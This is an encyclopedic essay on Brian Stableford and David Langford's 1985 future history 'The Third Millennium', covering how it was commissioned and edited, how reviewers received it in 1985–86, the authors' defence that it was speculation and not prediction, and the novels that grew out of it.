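# The Third Millennium by Brian Stableford and David Langford: its reception in 1985 and how its forecasts have held up

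## The book and how it was made

*The Third Millennium: A History of the World AD 2000–3000* is an illustrated book by the British science-fiction writers Brian Stableford and David Langford. Sidgwick & Jackson published it in London in 1985. It imitates a history book from the year 3000, whose narrators look back on the previous ten centuries. Science-fiction readers call this kind of invented account a future history. A future history is usually the background to a novel or a series of stories, but Stableford and Langford wrote only the background. Instead of a plot, the book has dates, the names of imaginary inventors, captioned photographs and an index.

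Bibliographers have had some trouble classifying *The Third Millennium*. Langford's website lists it as "futurological non-fiction", meaning writing that tries to describe the real future from present knowledge and trends. The index of *Locus*, the American science fiction trade magazine, lists it as "Half way between speculation and fiction". Stableford and Langford called it speculation and denied that it was prediction. The label affects how the book is judged, because a wrong date matters much less in a novel than in a forecast.

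Stableford (1948–2024) took a degree in biology at the University of York and then a doctorate there on the sociology of science fiction, as Edward James recalled in *Brian Stableford Obituary*. He lectured in sociology at the University of Reading until 1988. Langford, born in 1953, trained as a physicist and worked at the Atomic Weapons Research Establishment at Aldermaston. The Los Angeles Times reviewer called him a military physicist in *The Third Millenium* (1985), but he had left Aldermaston in 1980 to write for a living. His earlier books included *War in 2080* (1979), on the future of military technology, and, with Chris Morgan, *Facts and Fallacies* (1981), a collection of other people's failed forecasts. He and Stableford had both contributed to Peter Nicholls's *The Science in Science Fiction* (1982), so they knew each other's work before this commission.

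### The commission

The idea for *The Third Millennium* came from British book packagers, not from Stableford or Langford. The main account of how the book began is an interview Stableford gave Cheryl Morgan for the online magazine *Strange Horizons* in 2001. Packagers commission, illustrate and lay out a book, then sell the finished product to publishers. Stableford recalled that during their boom years London was briefly full of entrepreneurs who drew up glossy proposals for illustrated books, took them to the Frankfurt Book Fair, and hired a writer if a publisher was interested. In 1983 several of them had the idea at the same time that 1984, the year in which George Orwell set his novel, would be a good one for futurology.

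Other titles from those years fit his memory. Nigel Calder's *1984 and After* (1983) was subtitled "Changing Images of the Future". In September 1984 Sidgwick & Jackson, soon to be Stableford and Langford's British publisher, brought out *The 2024 Report*, subtitled "A Concise History of the Future 1974-2024". The London Review of Books discussed the Utopian world it described. *The Third Millennium* was therefore novel for its length, not for being a history of the future.

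David Reynolds, of the book-packaging firm Shuckburgh Reynolds, approached Stableford with a plan for an illustrated history of the next hundred years, written from a future perspective. Stableford replied that the next thousand might be more interesting. The longer span also affected the early chapters, because civilisation had to survive them for the history to reach 3000. In *A Load of Crystal Balls*, a comic speech from November 1985, Langford joked that he and Stableford set off doomsday weapons at intervals throughout the 21st century, and that the world escaped each time because their contract specified nine more centuries.

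Langford joined because one of the publishers considering the proposal complained that Stableford lacked the education to cover the physical sciences. The accounts agree on the division of labour. Ansible's *The Third Millennium*, a page on Langford's site, describes the book as Stableford's project, with an emphasis on biology and sociology, to which Langford added chapters on physics and technology. In the speech, Langford credited Stableford with sociology, biology, politics, economics and philosophy, and himself with "physics and SF conventions". They sometimes departed from this division. Langford says he set the date of the last nuclear skirmish in the book's history, and Stableford then decided that Japan would sink.

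The book came out after the year that had prompted it. Late delivery may be part of the reason, since Langford mentioned an editorial meeting about his excuses for delivering late.

### The thousand years

Stableford told Morgan that he and Langford decided at the outset to be as optimistic as they could. They still took an ecological catastrophe in the near future to be inevitable and wars with atomic and biological weapons to be highly likely, and they looked for a way something better could emerge. They supposed that disaster would bring people to accept that somebody has to manage the ecology of the whole planet, and that genetic engineering would make this feasible. Genetic engineering would also lengthen human life so much that people would have to plan far ahead, because those who made a mess would still be around to live in it. Permanent peace would follow from the same arrangement.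 Stableford calls this long life emortality, meaning that a person does not age but can still be killed.

The narrative opens with a series of disasters. Kirkus's review, *The Third Millennium* (1985), singled out the first nuclear strike since Nagasaki, which Israel carries out on the Libyan city of Sabha in 2011. More nuclear strikes follow, the last by Brazil on Argentina at New Year 2079. There are also famines, man-made plagues, terrible earthquakes and a rising sea that half submerges London. Oil takes more and more energy to extract, and societies live with austerity until fusion power arrives. Recovery comes through a powerful United Nations, which is funded at first by rents on high-seas farming and later has its headquarters in Antarctica. The arms race winds down in the 22nd century, and a worldwide fusion grid makes electricity almost free. The Los Angeles Times reviewer noted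 with some horror that the enforcement of monoculture farming during the recovery does away with a billion peasants.

From there biology drives most of the story. Engineered bacteria construct buildings. Nobody wins the Olympics of 2124, because designers tailor athletes to their events and have taken the fun out of the Games. Artificial photosynthesis, in which engineered organisms make protein, spreads through the world's agriculture, and by the 2290s people notice starlings evolving to peck holes in it. By 2485 there are mer-people with gills and flippers, and 26th-century geneticists bring back *Tyrannosaurus rex* as a vegetarian, mainly for fun. Other new human species live in space. Someone blows up the asteroid Ceres, a team of physicists invents an interstellar drive, and travellers meet aliens who resemble the humans already adapted to life in space. On Earth, large corporations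 eventually outgrow the United Nations. The millennium ends in a new ice age, with humanity made up of several long-lived species at peace with one another.

*The Third Millennium* devotes most of its pages to the early centuries. By the Los Angeles Times's count, about 160 of the 224 pages deal with the first 400 years. That is roughly 40 pages a century before 2400 and 11 a century after it, and the reviewer found the later part "considerably more vague". If the early pages were divided evenly by date, the years up to 2026 would fill about ten of them, which limits how much anyone can check so far.

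### Cuts, jokes and captions

Stableford told Morgan that Reynolds cut about 25,000 words from his typescript, removing "everything that bore the faintest resemblance to an explanation", and then demanded 23 extra "jokes" from Langford to make up the length and keep the reader amused. Morgan noted drily that Langford had been brought in for his expertise in physical science. Stableford said that his later career might look like a quixotic attempt to get those "murdered explanations" on record.

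Only Stableford gives these figures, and he was writing sixteen years after the event, still plainly aggrieved. Langford supports him on the jokes, however. In a speech given within months of publication, he described a packager who kept asking him to write "a bit of light relief" into Stableford's chapters. The cuts may also explain a gap that bothered a much later reader, who first came across the book in a library in the early 1990s. In encyclopedia.lol's *The Third Millennium*, this reader complained that the American medical system copes easily with one of the last great plagues and that the text never explains how. The typescript may have explained it, so anyone judging whether this future is plausible has to allow for the possibility that an editor cut the reasons.

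The packager, Shuckburgh Reynolds, was also responsible for the pictures. The fullest account of this stage by anyone who took part is Langford's speech to fans at Novacon 15, a science-fiction convention in Coventry. The speech is comic and needs to be read with care. Langford later reported in *Ansible 45* (1986), his newsletter, that the Birmingham fan group had found it "Too humorous". But he did make a definite complaint, that Shuckburgh Reynolds chose the illustrations and wrote captions without consulting him or Stableford, and that the two first saw the results when the final layout was already at a printer in Italy.

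Langford gave examples of pictures that did not match the text or captions. The caption to a photograph of computer storage through the ages mentioned tape cassettes, disks and bubble memory (a solid-state storage device of the period), but the "disk" was a 45 rpm single, and he had the packager telex a correction to Milan. Where the text described the undramatic failure of a fusion reactor, the artist had airbrushed a gigantic fireball. With minutes to spare, Langford dictated a new caption over the telephone that presented the picture as anti-nuclear propaganda from 2091. For a passage on containing a deadly virus, the art department supplied a picture of surgeons up to their elbows in a patient. Langford proposed explaining that the disease caused huge warts, which surgeons had to remove, and the packager changed "warts" to "cancer".

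Some of this can be confirmed. Langford made fun of a picture of the "Jack Spratt Grass Chop", a synthetic cutlet with blades of grass sticking out and a paper frill on the end, and the Los Angeles Times reviewer described the same picture as a photomontage of ordinary lawn in an ordinary frying pan. His bitterness about packagers also had a real history. In the speech he claimed that the packager of *The Science in Science Fiction* had taken more than £100,000 without owing its authors any royalties. Langford (1983) had set out the quarrel behind the joke two years earlier in his personal newsletter, *Cloud Chamber 21*. He wrote that the packager, a different firm called Roxby Press, had agreed to pay ten per cent of receipts, then chose to read this as ten per cent of what remained after it deducted £46,000 in costs. Both accounts are Langford's own, but the earlier one gives the contract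 terms and was not part of a stage performance.

No second source confirms the caption stories, but they are specific, and anyone with a copy of the hardback can compare them with the printed page. The dialogue is less reliable. Langford has Reynolds worry that sinking Japan will hurt sales there and suggest a Third World War between Finland, Albania, Puerto Rico and Liechtenstein, which would spare the big markets. A packager might well have worried about Japanese sales, but the suggested war is a joke, and so are the mafiosi who puzzle over the proofs in Milan.

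According to Langford, Reynolds also made small changes to the text because he feared libel. He suspected that the names of imaginary people had hidden meanings, and he had some reason to, since Stableford and Langford had made the science-fiction writer Tom Disch a 21st-century American president and slipped in several of their friends. Reynolds kept Disch but cut a reference to "Thatchertown (formerly Sellafield)", which would have renamed the site of Britain's best-known nuclear plant after Margaret Thatcher, then prime minister.

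The jacket had a small hologram set into the middle of it. Langford said that the packager planned a space scene, lost it for unexplained reasons, and substituted a stock image of a nautilus shell. Booksellers then pointed out that they had just seen the same shell on another publisher's book, and the final choice was two acorns. This account is apparently true, since the owner of a Canadian copy reported two acorns on the cover in a comment on the page for *The Third Millennium* at 45worlds, a site for collectors. But the encyclopedia.lol reader remembers a nautilus shell. Either he misremembers or one of the editions kept the earlier image.

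### Editions

Ansible's *Langford Bibliography* records that Sidgwick & Jackson published the book in hardback and paperback in 1985. The hardback was a landscape volume of 224 pages, 22 by 27 centimetres, priced at £12.95. Alfred A. Knopf published the American edition, also 224 pages, in late summer 1985, at $20.00 in hardback and $13.95 in paperback. Methuen published a hardback in Canada. A French translation followed in 1986 and a Japanese one at about the same time.

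In 1988 Paladin reissued the book in Britain as an ordinary upright paperback at £4.50. The bibliographic database Author Wars lists it with 319 numbered pages and a single four-page insert of black-and-white photographs. This edition dropped nearly all of the packager's pictures, so buyers got a book to read straight through.

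## What reviewers said in 1985 and 1986

Reviewers found *The Third Millennium* full of invention but disagreed about whether its future made sense. The two favourable notices were short and appeared in American publications that help librarians and booksellers decide what to order. The Los Angeles Times ran a longer, mostly hostile review with much more argument.

### The favourable notices

The Kirkus reviewer thought the book one of the most peculiar of the year and liked it a great deal. The reviewer called the history plausible and detailed, and described Stableford and Langford's outlook as "upbeat and progressive". Much of the appeal was the book's range, which the reviewer thought did justice to war, philosophy, cosmetic surgery, sexual tastes and every other human activity. The reviewer mentioned the book's nuclear strike of 2011 but told pessimists to note how the arms race ends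 in the 22nd century, "a victim of cool heads and a cold economy".

Kirkus used the word "plausible" without arguing for it. The notice is a single paragraph, and most of it describes events and pictures. The reviewer enjoyed the mock photographs of mer-people, who looked like Daryl Hannah (the actress had played a mermaid in the film *Splash* the year before), a snapshot of a child playing outside Amundsen City in Antarctica, and an advertisement for a "3-V" show about Deathwish Hehir, a 24th-century adventuress. A reader could enjoy all of these without thinking any of the events likely, so the notice is better evidence that the book presented its future convincingly than that its forecasts were sound.

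Constance L. Foster of Western Kentucky University reviewed the book in Library Journal, a magazine for American librarians, and recommended it to public and academic libraries. She picked out its computerised infantrymen, artificial pets, settlements on the Moon and volcanic destruction of Japan. She thought its sequence of crisis, recovery and transformation would provoke readers into accepting "a new concept of science fiction". She did not say whether she thought the future the book described was probable.

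She also admired the photography and mentioned a holographic nautilus shell on the cover. British booksellers had objected to the shell, so it seems to have stayed on the American edition despite their complaints, or at least on the copies Knopf sent to reviewers. Both reviews praised the pictures, which the packager had chosen without asking Stableford or Langford.

### The Los Angeles Times's objections

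The Los Angeles Times reviewed the book on 24 November 1985. The reviewer granted that writing a history of the world before it happens was a bold idea, but described the book's more cheerful inventions as "technofreak delusions" and said they would appeal to engineers, who forget "how much of human life does not compute".

The reviewer's main objection was to the book's account of what causes historical change. The reviewer saw it as a series of technical developments with a political history attached, written in a style that sounded like a parody of an encyclopedia. It includes electric cars, helium airships and holographic video, as many other forecasts did. The reviewer argued that outside the laboratory, people's motives and standards are social, and have more to do with moral, religious, economic and political ideas than with technology. If that is right, a historian has to explain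 why people would want a worldwide fusion grid, or windowless houses whose occupants prefer the glow of living organisms to sunlight, and who would pay for them and who would object, as well as showing that engineers could build them. The reviewer added that enthusiasts had once promised electricity too cheap to meter from nuclear fission, and that Stableford and Langford were now promising it from fusion.

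The reviewer's second objection was that Stableford and Langford admit the limits of traditional engineering but then treat bioengineering as a new cure for everything. When a problem comes up, somebody creates an organism to deal with it. The reviewer replied that most human interventions in nature have led to instability and impoverishment at best, and to catastrophe at worst.

The reviewer blamed these faults on Stableford and Langford's scientific training, saying that scientists most enjoy work that is "technically sweet", a phrase from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb. This explanation is wrong, or at best half right, for Stableford, who was a sociology lecturer.

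A sociologist can still write a history that neglects society, so the objection has to be tested against the book's contents, which clearly include some politics. Langford's speech mentions a passage that treats Soviet Marxism as the last of the world's great doomed religions. Another compares the American "Star Wars" missile-defence project unfavourably with the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. In a third, Birmingham goes bankrupt after investing in a magnetic-levitation underground railway. If Kirkus described the book correctly, the arms race ends because of prudence and a shortage of money, without any new invention.

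The reviewer's objection is stronger if it means that politics is present but seldom changes the course of events. Stableford's own outline of the book partly supports it, since the permanent peace depends on the long lives that biologists provide. That link rests on a debatable claim about human motives, because people with centuries ahead of them might also fight harder to keep what they have. But in the same outline, an ecological disaster changes people's minds before genetic engineering can be of much use, so the objection fits the later centuries better than the early ones.

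The charge that bioengineering cures everything is also too simple, because biology in this history does a great deal of harm before it does good. Langford says that he and Stableford included three genetically engineered plagues, and the reviewer knew that human-caused plagues were among the book's disasters. The reviewer could still fairly answer that biology supplies nearly all of the remedies.

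### Starlings and peasants

The Los Angeles Times reviewer complained of the book's "maddening irrelevant detail" and warned that anyone it put to sleep would miss the good part. The reviewer's best example was the passage on artificial photosynthesis, which the book calls Solid Artificial Photosynthesis, or SAP. The passage begins by saying the work was done "by Tamlyn in Florida and Jory in California", who never appear again, then by somebody in Texas, Australians in Queensland, Indians and Chinese, and finally Brazilians.

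In The Third Millennium, people take from about 2282 until some time in the 2290s to notice that the new SAP systems suffer more weather damage than ordinary plants do. They are just as slow to notice the hole-pecking starlings. The reviewer wrote that peasants would have spotted either problem in minutes. But no peasants are left, because corporate agriculture has already eliminated a billion of them by systematically enforcing monoculture, the growing of a single crop over large areas.

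The reviewer thought Stableford and Langford had not noticed this irony in their own book. They treated the removal of the peasants as a purely technical choice and seemed unaware of the problems of real monocultures.

This is hard to answer as criticism of the storytelling, because the book has all the material for a good episode but, by the reviewer's account, never connects the missing farmers with the missed damage. It is weaker as evidence of what Stableford and Langford understood. They invented the weather damage, the starlings and the long delay, so they can hardly have thought that SAP was free of trouble. Their narrators are also supposed to be historians in the year 3000, who might well be complacent about peasants roughly as remote from them as medieval villagers are from us. Stableford and Langford may have meant that complacency as a joke, but the review quotes nothing from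 the passage about the peasants that would show whether they did. It also leaves unclear whether the billion peasants were driven off the land or killed, since the reviewer first writes "eliminated" and later "exterminated".

### A history without a story

The reviewer's last major complaint was that *The Third Millennium* lacked the beginning, middle and end that a history needs. The reviewer found it "monumentally tedious to read", an unending procession of details connected only by chronology. The reviewer did not want a novel, and was relieved that the book avoided both the invented dynasties of Frank Herbert's *Dune* and the thin characters of much other science fiction. But the reviewer considered it only an outline, and held up as a model Will Durant's *The Story of Civilization*, a popular history in many volumes which shows that a writer can organise vast events so that people want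 to read about them.

Even the contact with aliens disappointed the reviewer. *The Third Millennium* makes little of the meeting and explains the aliens' familiar looks by the principle that form follows function. The idea is reasonable in biology, where unrelated animals that live in similar ways often evolve similar shapes, but it takes most of the surprise out of the event.

The reviewer thought the book's main virtue was to give a sense of what it means to think on "a time scale appropriate to human survival". It showed how people might become just wise enough to avoid blowing themselves up and to limit their population by choice rather than through famine and disease. This is a large concession from someone who thought the book ignored morals and politics, because that kind of wisdom is moral and political.

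The reviewer also enjoyed the understated and sometimes undergraduate humour, such as an engineered super-fish called Moby Cod, and gave the authors fairly good marks for ingenuity. The reviewer found their future "chaos physics" rudimentarily plausible, though not nearly as good as the physics Ursula Le Guin invented for *The Dispossessed*, but objected that almost everything else in the book was also no more than rudimentarily probable.

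### How much the cuts explain

What Stableford told Morgan about the cuts is a good reply to the complaint about detail. An editor who takes out reasons and leaves in results could easily produce something like the SAP passage, where the reader learns that work moved from Florida to Queensland but not what anybody there contributed.

It explains the other complaints much less well. The missing explanations would have made the book easier to believe, but they would not have given it a beginning, a middle and an end. The neglect of politics is harder to judge. The typescript may have discussed the drawbacks of monoculture, in which case the packager removed the awareness that the reviewer found lacking. But nothing in Stableford's account shows that it did, and he and Langford had decided from the start to let biology bring about a lasting peace.

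The Los Angeles Times reviewer liked the humour in both the text and the pictures. The packager also deserves some credit for that praise, since he had asked for more jokes.

### The science-fiction magazines

At least three science-fiction magazines also reviewed the book. Author Wars lists reviews by David Pringle in issue 13 of *Interzone* (Autumn 1985), a British magazine he co-edited, and by Andrew Andrews in the Spring 1986 issue of Richard E. Geis's *Science Fiction Review*. Cross (2011), an online index to the British Science Fiction Association's magazine *Vector*, lists a review by the novelist Geoff Ryman in issue 129 (December 1985 and January 1986).

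These indexes give names and dates but don't record whether the reviewers liked the book. The two favourable notices and one hostile review are therefore a poor guide to how it was received, especially in Britain, since all three appeared in America. Pringle and Ryman would also have been better able than a general reviewer to compare it with other future histories.

Locus listed the American edition, which Knopf published in the summer of 1985, as "Scenario futurology" and gave no opinion of it, though its listings sometimes did include one. That summer it recommended Bruce Sterling's novel *Schismatrix*, which also follows humans as they remake themselves into new forms, as a remarkable vision of the future. Locus ran no full review of *The Third Millennium* between December 1985 and September 1986, but it could have run one before December.

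### Newspapers and radio

For the British press and radio the only witness is Langford, who told these encounters for laughs in his convention speech.

An interviewer on Radio Oxford accused Stableford and Langford of wishful thinking. Langford's serious answer was that a book has to be a little optimistic about the immediate future to reach the year 3000 without 950 repetitive years of barbarism. By his account, he said on air that they had thrown out many short-term events because they seemed like wishful thinking, and when asked for an example, he suggested a meteorite hitting Margaret Thatcher in the spring of 1986. He says the interviewer giggled for three minutes and then began to explain that the station did not share its guests' opinions.

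The interviewer's criticism resembles the Los Angeles Times's remark about "cheerful fantasies", and Langford answered only part of it. A thousand-year history needs a civilisation that survives, but not almost free electricity or a permanent peace.

The newspapers seem to have been more interested in Stableford and Langford than in their forecasts. The Telegraph's science reporter portrayed them as typical mad scientists, and Langford thought this was because he had laughed when the reporter admitted to knowing nothing about nuclear fusion. Stableford changed the subject to sociology before Langford could demonstrate fusion with two sugar lumps. A Telegraph photographer then led the pair around Reading University in search of stark, futuristic backgrounds, including a fire escape and a slope covered in nettles, but they refused to pose in a tree.

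The local papers in Reading, where Stableford and Langford both lived, asked what the book forecast for the town. It had no forecast for Reading, so the two men offered a passage in which reading survives in the 28th century despite competition from direct transfer of information to the brain. The pun works only in print because the town's name rhymes with "bedding".

Some critics who knew German objected to the name Misttafelwein GmbH, which the book gives to a wine company. *Mist* is German for manure, and Langford claimed to be shocked when he found out.

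The Guardian made a more substantial complaint. Langford says the paper "got very shirty" about what it took to be a slighting reference to solar power. This is the only objection he reports to the book's treatment of a particular technology. He doesn't say whether it appeared in a review, an interview or some other article, and his only reply was a joke about subjects on which Man must not make jokes. He also guessed at other groups the book would annoy, including the Soviet government, the Channel ferry companies and American supporters of Star Wars.

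## The authors' defence: speculation, not prediction

Stableford and Langford answered most doubts about their future by saying they had never claimed it would happen. In his Novacon speech Langford explained this with a game called Cheat the Prophet, from G. K. Chesterton's 1904 novel *The Napoleon of Notting Hill*. The players listen respectfully while clever men explain what the next generation will do. They wait for the men to die, bury them nicely, then do something else. Langford said the safest way to avoid losing was not to play, "or at least, pretend not to play". He and Stableford therefore spent hours telling the packagers that the book was speculation, not prediction.

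Later in the speech, Langford corrected himself from "prediction" to "speculation" with an "ahem!", and the two men went on using the same defence for years. Langford's 1991 convention piece, *Six and a Half Things You Didn't Know About Brian Stableford*, includes a radio interview that he made up as typical of several broadcasts. In it, Stableford calls the book "an imaginative history of the future" and says that nobody can have a Third World War in 1995 and still have plenty of history between 2000 and 3000. The interviewer then reads out a random sentence and asks on what grounds they make this very daring prediction. Because the exchange is invented, it shows what the two liked to say more than what they said on any one day. Langford also gives himself a line admitting to "a bit of wishful thinking about the gloomy bits", which was roughly what Radio Oxford had accused them of.

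The argument is better than the jokes suggest. A history that runs to the year 3000 needs survivors, so Stableford and Langford chose one future that has them and described it in detail, without saying how likely that survival was. A reader who expects nuclear war to destroy civilisation by 2050 therefore does not contradict them. It also matters little if one event does not happen on its date, because any single path through a thousand years will be wrong in nearly all its details. Readers can still get from the book a sense of how one development might lead to another.

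### Trends, hedges and safe bets

Langford also defended the book by mocking other ways of writing about the future. One was wishful thinking, which he illustrated with General Sir John Hackett's *The Third World War*. In Hackett's book the Soviet Union destroys Birmingham, NATO drops four bombs on Minsk in reply, and the Soviet state promptly collapses.

Another was a game he called Spot the Trend. He joked that pundits in 1982 had graphed sales and concluded that everyone in Britain, goldfish included, would own 38.61 home computers within three years. The American designer Buckminster Fuller had supposed that everyone would eventually be able to afford a private space shuttle, because the world economy would always grow by at least 4 per cent a year. Extending trends in this way becomes less plausible over longer periods, and nobody could write a history of the third millennium by doing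 it. At 4 per cent compound growth, an economy becomes about 50 times larger in a century, which is at least imaginable, but about a hundred million billion times larger in a thousand years.

Langford's last target was Herman Kahn of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, who specialised in what he called "surprise-free futures". In Langford's parody, Kahn applies an IQ of 200 to the entire political and economic state of the Earth and warns that South Africa may or may not have some trouble before the year 2000. Langford borrowed part of the joke from the critic Clive James, who had watched Kahn on the BBC in 1974. James invented a unit of time, the Hermie, based on Kahn's habit of running together five, ten, fifteen, twenty and twenty-five years from now. By James's law, whatever is going on today will continue and intensify over the next Hermie, unless something stops it. No event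 could show this to be false, so a listener learns nothing from it.

Langford then admitted that he and Stableford had taken "lots of safe options" themselves. The safest was to put a runaway greenhouse effect near the beginning of the millennium and an ice age at the end. He thought genetic engineering would obviously be big business unless research stalled or somebody banned it, and he considered man-made plague another good bet. One of the book's three plagues resembled AIDS, but he acknowledged that they hadn't predicted the disease, because it was already known when they wrote the book.

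These admissions weaken the disclaimer, because people who are only speculating don't need safe bets. It is also awkward to laugh at Kahn for never risking a definite claim and then deny that one's own definite claims are claims. Still, definite claims give readers more to discuss than Kahn's forecast of trouble in South Africa, which, as Langford tells it, gives them nothing. The Los Angeles Times reviewer had a good deal to discuss in the starlings and the missing peasants, because Stableford and Langford had said what happened, roughly when, and to whom.

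Some of the book's inventions rest on a guess about what people enjoy. Langford conceded that there was no particular economic reason to bring back *Tyrannosaurus rex*, but he and Stableford thought the idea was fun and reckoned that people with the technology would agree. For the same reason, he expected somebody to build robots in human form as soon as it was possible, even though the human shape is inefficient for most work. One such robot in the book reads a lot of Dostoevsky and becomes suicidal. This only partly answers the complaint that the book's engineers forget about human motives, because it covers pets and robots, while the complaint was about farms and power stations.

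### Stableford's argument

Stableford gave a more serious defence in 2001, when he told Morgan why the book had left explanations out. He said that he and Langford had thought the ecological catastrophe inevitable and the wars highly likely, but he claimed only that the recovery was "possible to imagine".

The recovery depends on disaster leading people to manage the planet's ecology, and on that management bringing lasting peace. People have the means to do this through genetic engineering, and they have a reason to plan ahead because they live long lives.

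It is doubtful that disaster would lead to management, because people can recognise that something is necessary and still not do it. It is also unclear who would do the managing. In the 1985 book it is largely the United Nations, until corporations outgrow it. By 2001 Stableford tended to assume that governments would become less relevant as big corporations acquired all the real power. He liked to write about scientists who save mankind without permission, but told Morgan this was mainly because it made better drama. A corporation with long-lived shareholders might plan carefully for its own property and still neglect everyone else's.

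The step to peace is weaker still. A shared interest in the oceans gives countries a reason to cooperate over them, but they could go on fighting about land, religion or who pays. Stableford said more about this in the same interview, when Morgan asked whether people were already taking fewer risks as they lived longer, like the characters in two of Stableford's novels. He said they were to some extent, because people who can live comfortable and protected lives come to expect them. He supposed that once tiny machines can repair injuries and control pain, there will be a reckless phase in which some people become addicted to extreme sports. After that, he expected most people on Earth to settle for a quiet and nearly risk-free existence. The adventurous would leave to colonise the solar system, making the remaining population more cautious.

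This would help the argument considerably. A planet whose restless people have emigrated might well avoid war, even if long life alone did not make anyone peaceful. But Stableford offered this emigration as an assumption of the stories he wrote after 1985, so it may not have been among the explanations the packager cut.

### How much the defence covers

The American publisher contradicted the disclaimer on the book's jacket. According to Langford, the blurb asked whether we can predict what the next thousand years hold, and answered that Stableford and Langford "believe we can". He joked that they woke up screaming for several nights afterwards. A blurb is poor evidence of what authors think, and Langford objected to this one within months of publication, long before any of the dates had passed, so the disclaimer was not an excuse made up after the forecasts had failed. But Americans who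 bought the book could reasonably read it as a forecast, because the jacket presented it as one.

The exact dates and places are a different matter, because Stableford and Langford wrote those themselves. There is a good literary reason for them, since a history book without dates would not look like one, and a historian in the year 3000 would know when a war began. Langford also knew that dates get forecasters into trouble. Hackett had put the destruction of Birmingham on 20 August 1985, and Langford, speaking that November, pointed out that Birmingham was still there. He said that he and Stableford would not have to start making excuses until their Israeli bomb failed to hit Libya in 2011, by which time every copy of the book, and perhaps the two of them, would have crumbled to dust. He was joking, but he assumed that a missed date would need an excuse, which it would not in a work of pure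 speculation.

No such excuse from Langford has come to light. If he made one, it may be in his August 2011 interview with *Locus* or his monthly column for the magazine *SFX*, both of which are in Ansible's list of his journalism. His known later remarks are about who deserves credit for the book. After Stableford's death, Langford (2024) wrote in *Ansible 440* that "Brian was very much the senior partner". He was just as modest in *Architects of Emortality*, his 1999 review of one of Stableford's novels, where he said he was "billed as co-author" for contributing some speculative physics and space technology. The same review calls the book "coffee-table futurology", and Ansible also describes it as futurology, so even Langford did not keep strictly to the distinction between speculation and prediction.

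The defence works well against anyone who counts the dates the book got wrong. It also partly answers readers who find it implausible that civilisation survives so many nuclear strikes, since a thousand-year history needs survivors.

The disclaimer doesn't address the Los Angeles Times's main objection, that technical inventions drive this history while beliefs and interests hardly matter. Stableford's argument about disaster, management and peace is a claim about how societies behave, and whether it is right doesn't depend on whether the book's dates are. The disclaimer also doesn't address the complaint that the book is tedious. And it can't cover the two things that Stableford called inevitable and highly likely. Those are predictions in the ordinary sense, and he still stood by them in 2001, or at least did not take them back.

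Another defence is that all writing about the future is really about the present. The reader at encyclopedia.lol ended a mostly disappointed account of the book by saying that it reflects its own time, as perhaps all speculative fiction does. Langford had defended George Orwell in a similar way. When Isaac Asimov called *1984* very bad science fiction because it "does not resemble the real world of the 1980s", Langford answered that Orwell was writing about trends of his own day. This defence suits Orwell, whose novel was a warning, better than it suits Stableford, who wanted to persuade readers that a particular good future was possible. Stableford's case depends on getting at least the general conditions of the future right.

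### The stories and novels

Stableford spent much of the next 17 years putting the argument into fiction. He told Morgan that he had given up writing fiction in 1981 to concentrate on his academic career. His first new story, written in 1986, was "... And He Not Busy Being Born", a mock biography modelled on the old Utopian novels in which a sleeper wakes in the future. Its middle section summarises the history in *The Third Millennium*. He then wrote more mock biographies, about the trials of future genetic engineers.

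When the collection *Sexual Chemistry* (1991) was new, Langford wrote that it consisted largely of stories related to the future history in *The Third Millennium*. He added that his local Blackwell's had put it on the popular science shelves, presumably because of the title.

The novels took longer. In 1987 publishers turned down the first one, a murder mystery called *Les Fleurs du Mal* in which the weapons are specially designed flowers. In the mid-1990s Stableford sold three of his ideas as novellas, and two earned nominations for the Hugo and Nebula, the main American science-fiction awards. He then planned six connected novels. Every science-fiction publisher in Britain rejected the series, but David Hartwell of the American firm Tor agreed to commission the books one or two at a time.

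*Inherit the Earth* (1998) is set in the late 22nd century. *Architects of Emortality* (1999), the flower mystery under a new title, is set near the end of the 25th, when humans whose bodies can be rejuvenated only a few times are giving way to engineered emortals. *The Fountains of Youth* (2000) is closest in form to the 1985 book, since it grew out of a novella that combined an emortal historian's life with his history of death from the Neolithic to the end of the third millennium. *The Cassandra Complex* (2001) returns to the start of the story. In *Dark Ararat* (2002), colonists from a starship launched in the late 21st century meet intelligent aliens on a distant planet, and in *The Omega Expedition* (2002), people from earlier ages wake and must choose among several kinds of emortality.

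Stableford called the background of these novels an "appropriately updated version" of the book's history. The updating fits the claim that the book was speculation, since a novelist can revise an invented history freely, while a forecaster who did so would be admitting mistakes. The parts he kept are a fair guide to what he had meant seriously. Rich Horton's *Reviews of Brian Stableford's work, in his memory* (2024), which reprints reviews from the early 2000s, describes the novels' 21st century, in which Plague Wars nearly destroy humanity and the ecosystem almost collapses. Biotechnology produces the plagues, then rescues the biosphere and makes emortality possible. The novels keep the argument that Stableford gave Morgan but drop most of the 1985 dates.

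Peace is less secure in the novels. Horton says the main part of *The Omega Expedition* concerns the threat of a devastating war, after people have achieved emortality. The threat may be there only because a thriller needs one, since Stableford described the novel's thriller element as "a hollow sham".

In 1985 the Los Angeles Times had objected that the book gave details without reasons. Fifteen years later, Stableford's novels had room for the kind of explanation that the packager had cut, and some reviewers thought there was too much of it. Horton found *The Omega Expedition* absorbing but said that it offered lots of talk, "arguably too much", in place of action. Langford complained mildly that the hero of *Inherit the Earth* keeps getting kidnapped and then listening to another lecture on the state of the plot.

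### The Encyclopedia and the obituaries

In the SF Encyclopedia's *Stableford, Brian M*, John Clute and David Pringle give the most considered judgement of the book's place in Stableford's work. Pringle had reviewed the book for *Interzone* in 1985. The two treat it as the start of a "long experiment in describing the future" and say that it underlies the six novels, which they consider his most ambitious science fiction. They also call it a vision of Utopia, "with an optimism less forthright than in previous similar work", which is surprising because Stableford remembered trying to be as optimistic as possible.

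The earlier work they have in mind is probably *The 2024 Report* (1984). According to the entry, Stableford wrote it with Norman and Christopher Macrae, and it shows technology bringing huge benefits to small self-governing communities. If that is right, Stableford had already helped to write a more cheerful history of the future before *The Third Millennium* came out.

The Encyclopedia has close ties to both men, so it is not a neutral source. Langford is one of its chief editors and, according to Ansible, shared the Hugo that its third edition won. Stableford was a contributing editor of the first two editions and wrote about 182,000 words for it. After he died, the SF Encyclopedia's *Brian Stableford (1948-2024)* (2024) called him a valued long-time friend of the principal editors. Clute and Pringle do criticise him, though, finding a certain remoteness in much of his early fiction and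 describing his productivity as sometimes indiscriminate. They discuss the outlook of *The Third Millennium* and what grew out of it, but offer no opinion on its forecasts.

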